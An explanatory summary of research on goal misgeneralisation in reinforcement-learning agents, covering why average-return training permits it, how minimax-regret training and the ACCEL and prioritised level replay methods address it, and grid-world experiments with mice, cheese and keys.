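Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to that corner and ignore cheese elsewhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training for average return allows goal misgeneralization. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1 percent of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore produce such a mouse, though the theorem does not show that it will.

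A regret-maximising adversary would instead choose mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best for any mix of levels in the set. This holds because, if the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level.

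The guarantee requires correct rewards and an adversary that can find and use the revealing levels, but nobody needs to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. If the agent cannot see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the difference between the smallest possible maximum regret and the irreducible regret of the levels the agent meets after deployment. In Beukman and colleagues' example, this difference is 1 for an agent deployed only in ordinary mazes, where the best possible return is 0.9, so the guarantee is vacuous.

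The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, the wrong goal was the corner, and in the second it was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the mouse had to open chests with keys but could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They compared training on random levels with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay keeps the random levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again, and ACCEL also makes edited copies of them.

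With random levels, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds unless revealing levels made up about 10 percent of training. In the dish world, 1 percent was enough. Both regret-based methods worked at 1 percent in the corner world. When ACCEL measured regret against each level's exact best return, it worked in all three worlds at every share of revealing levels above zero. Regret-based training took about twice as long, because the agent also had to play levels just to estimate their regret. But training longer on random levels did not make up the difference. In the dish world, when revealing levels were rare, 1.5 billion steps of random training were less effective than 200 million steps with most regret-based methods.

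Training on the lowest return failed even when the cheese was in its usual place. In most runs in the corner world, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 percent of the mazes in the adversary's collection, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner.

Regret-based training also failed in some cases. Prioritised level replay can only reuse levels that have already appeared, so it became less reliable as revealing levels became rarer. The main version of ACCEL could copy revealing levels but not create them, so it could not correct the mouse when their share was zero. A version that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even then.

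The most serious failure was in the key world, where ACCEL did worse than random training when its benchmark was the highest return seen so far in each level instead of the exact best return. The revealing levels there contain few chests, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance. This made the benchmark too low, and ACCEL trained the mouse too little on the levels it most needed. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds flaws in the common regret estimates on hard levels and proposes a replacement.
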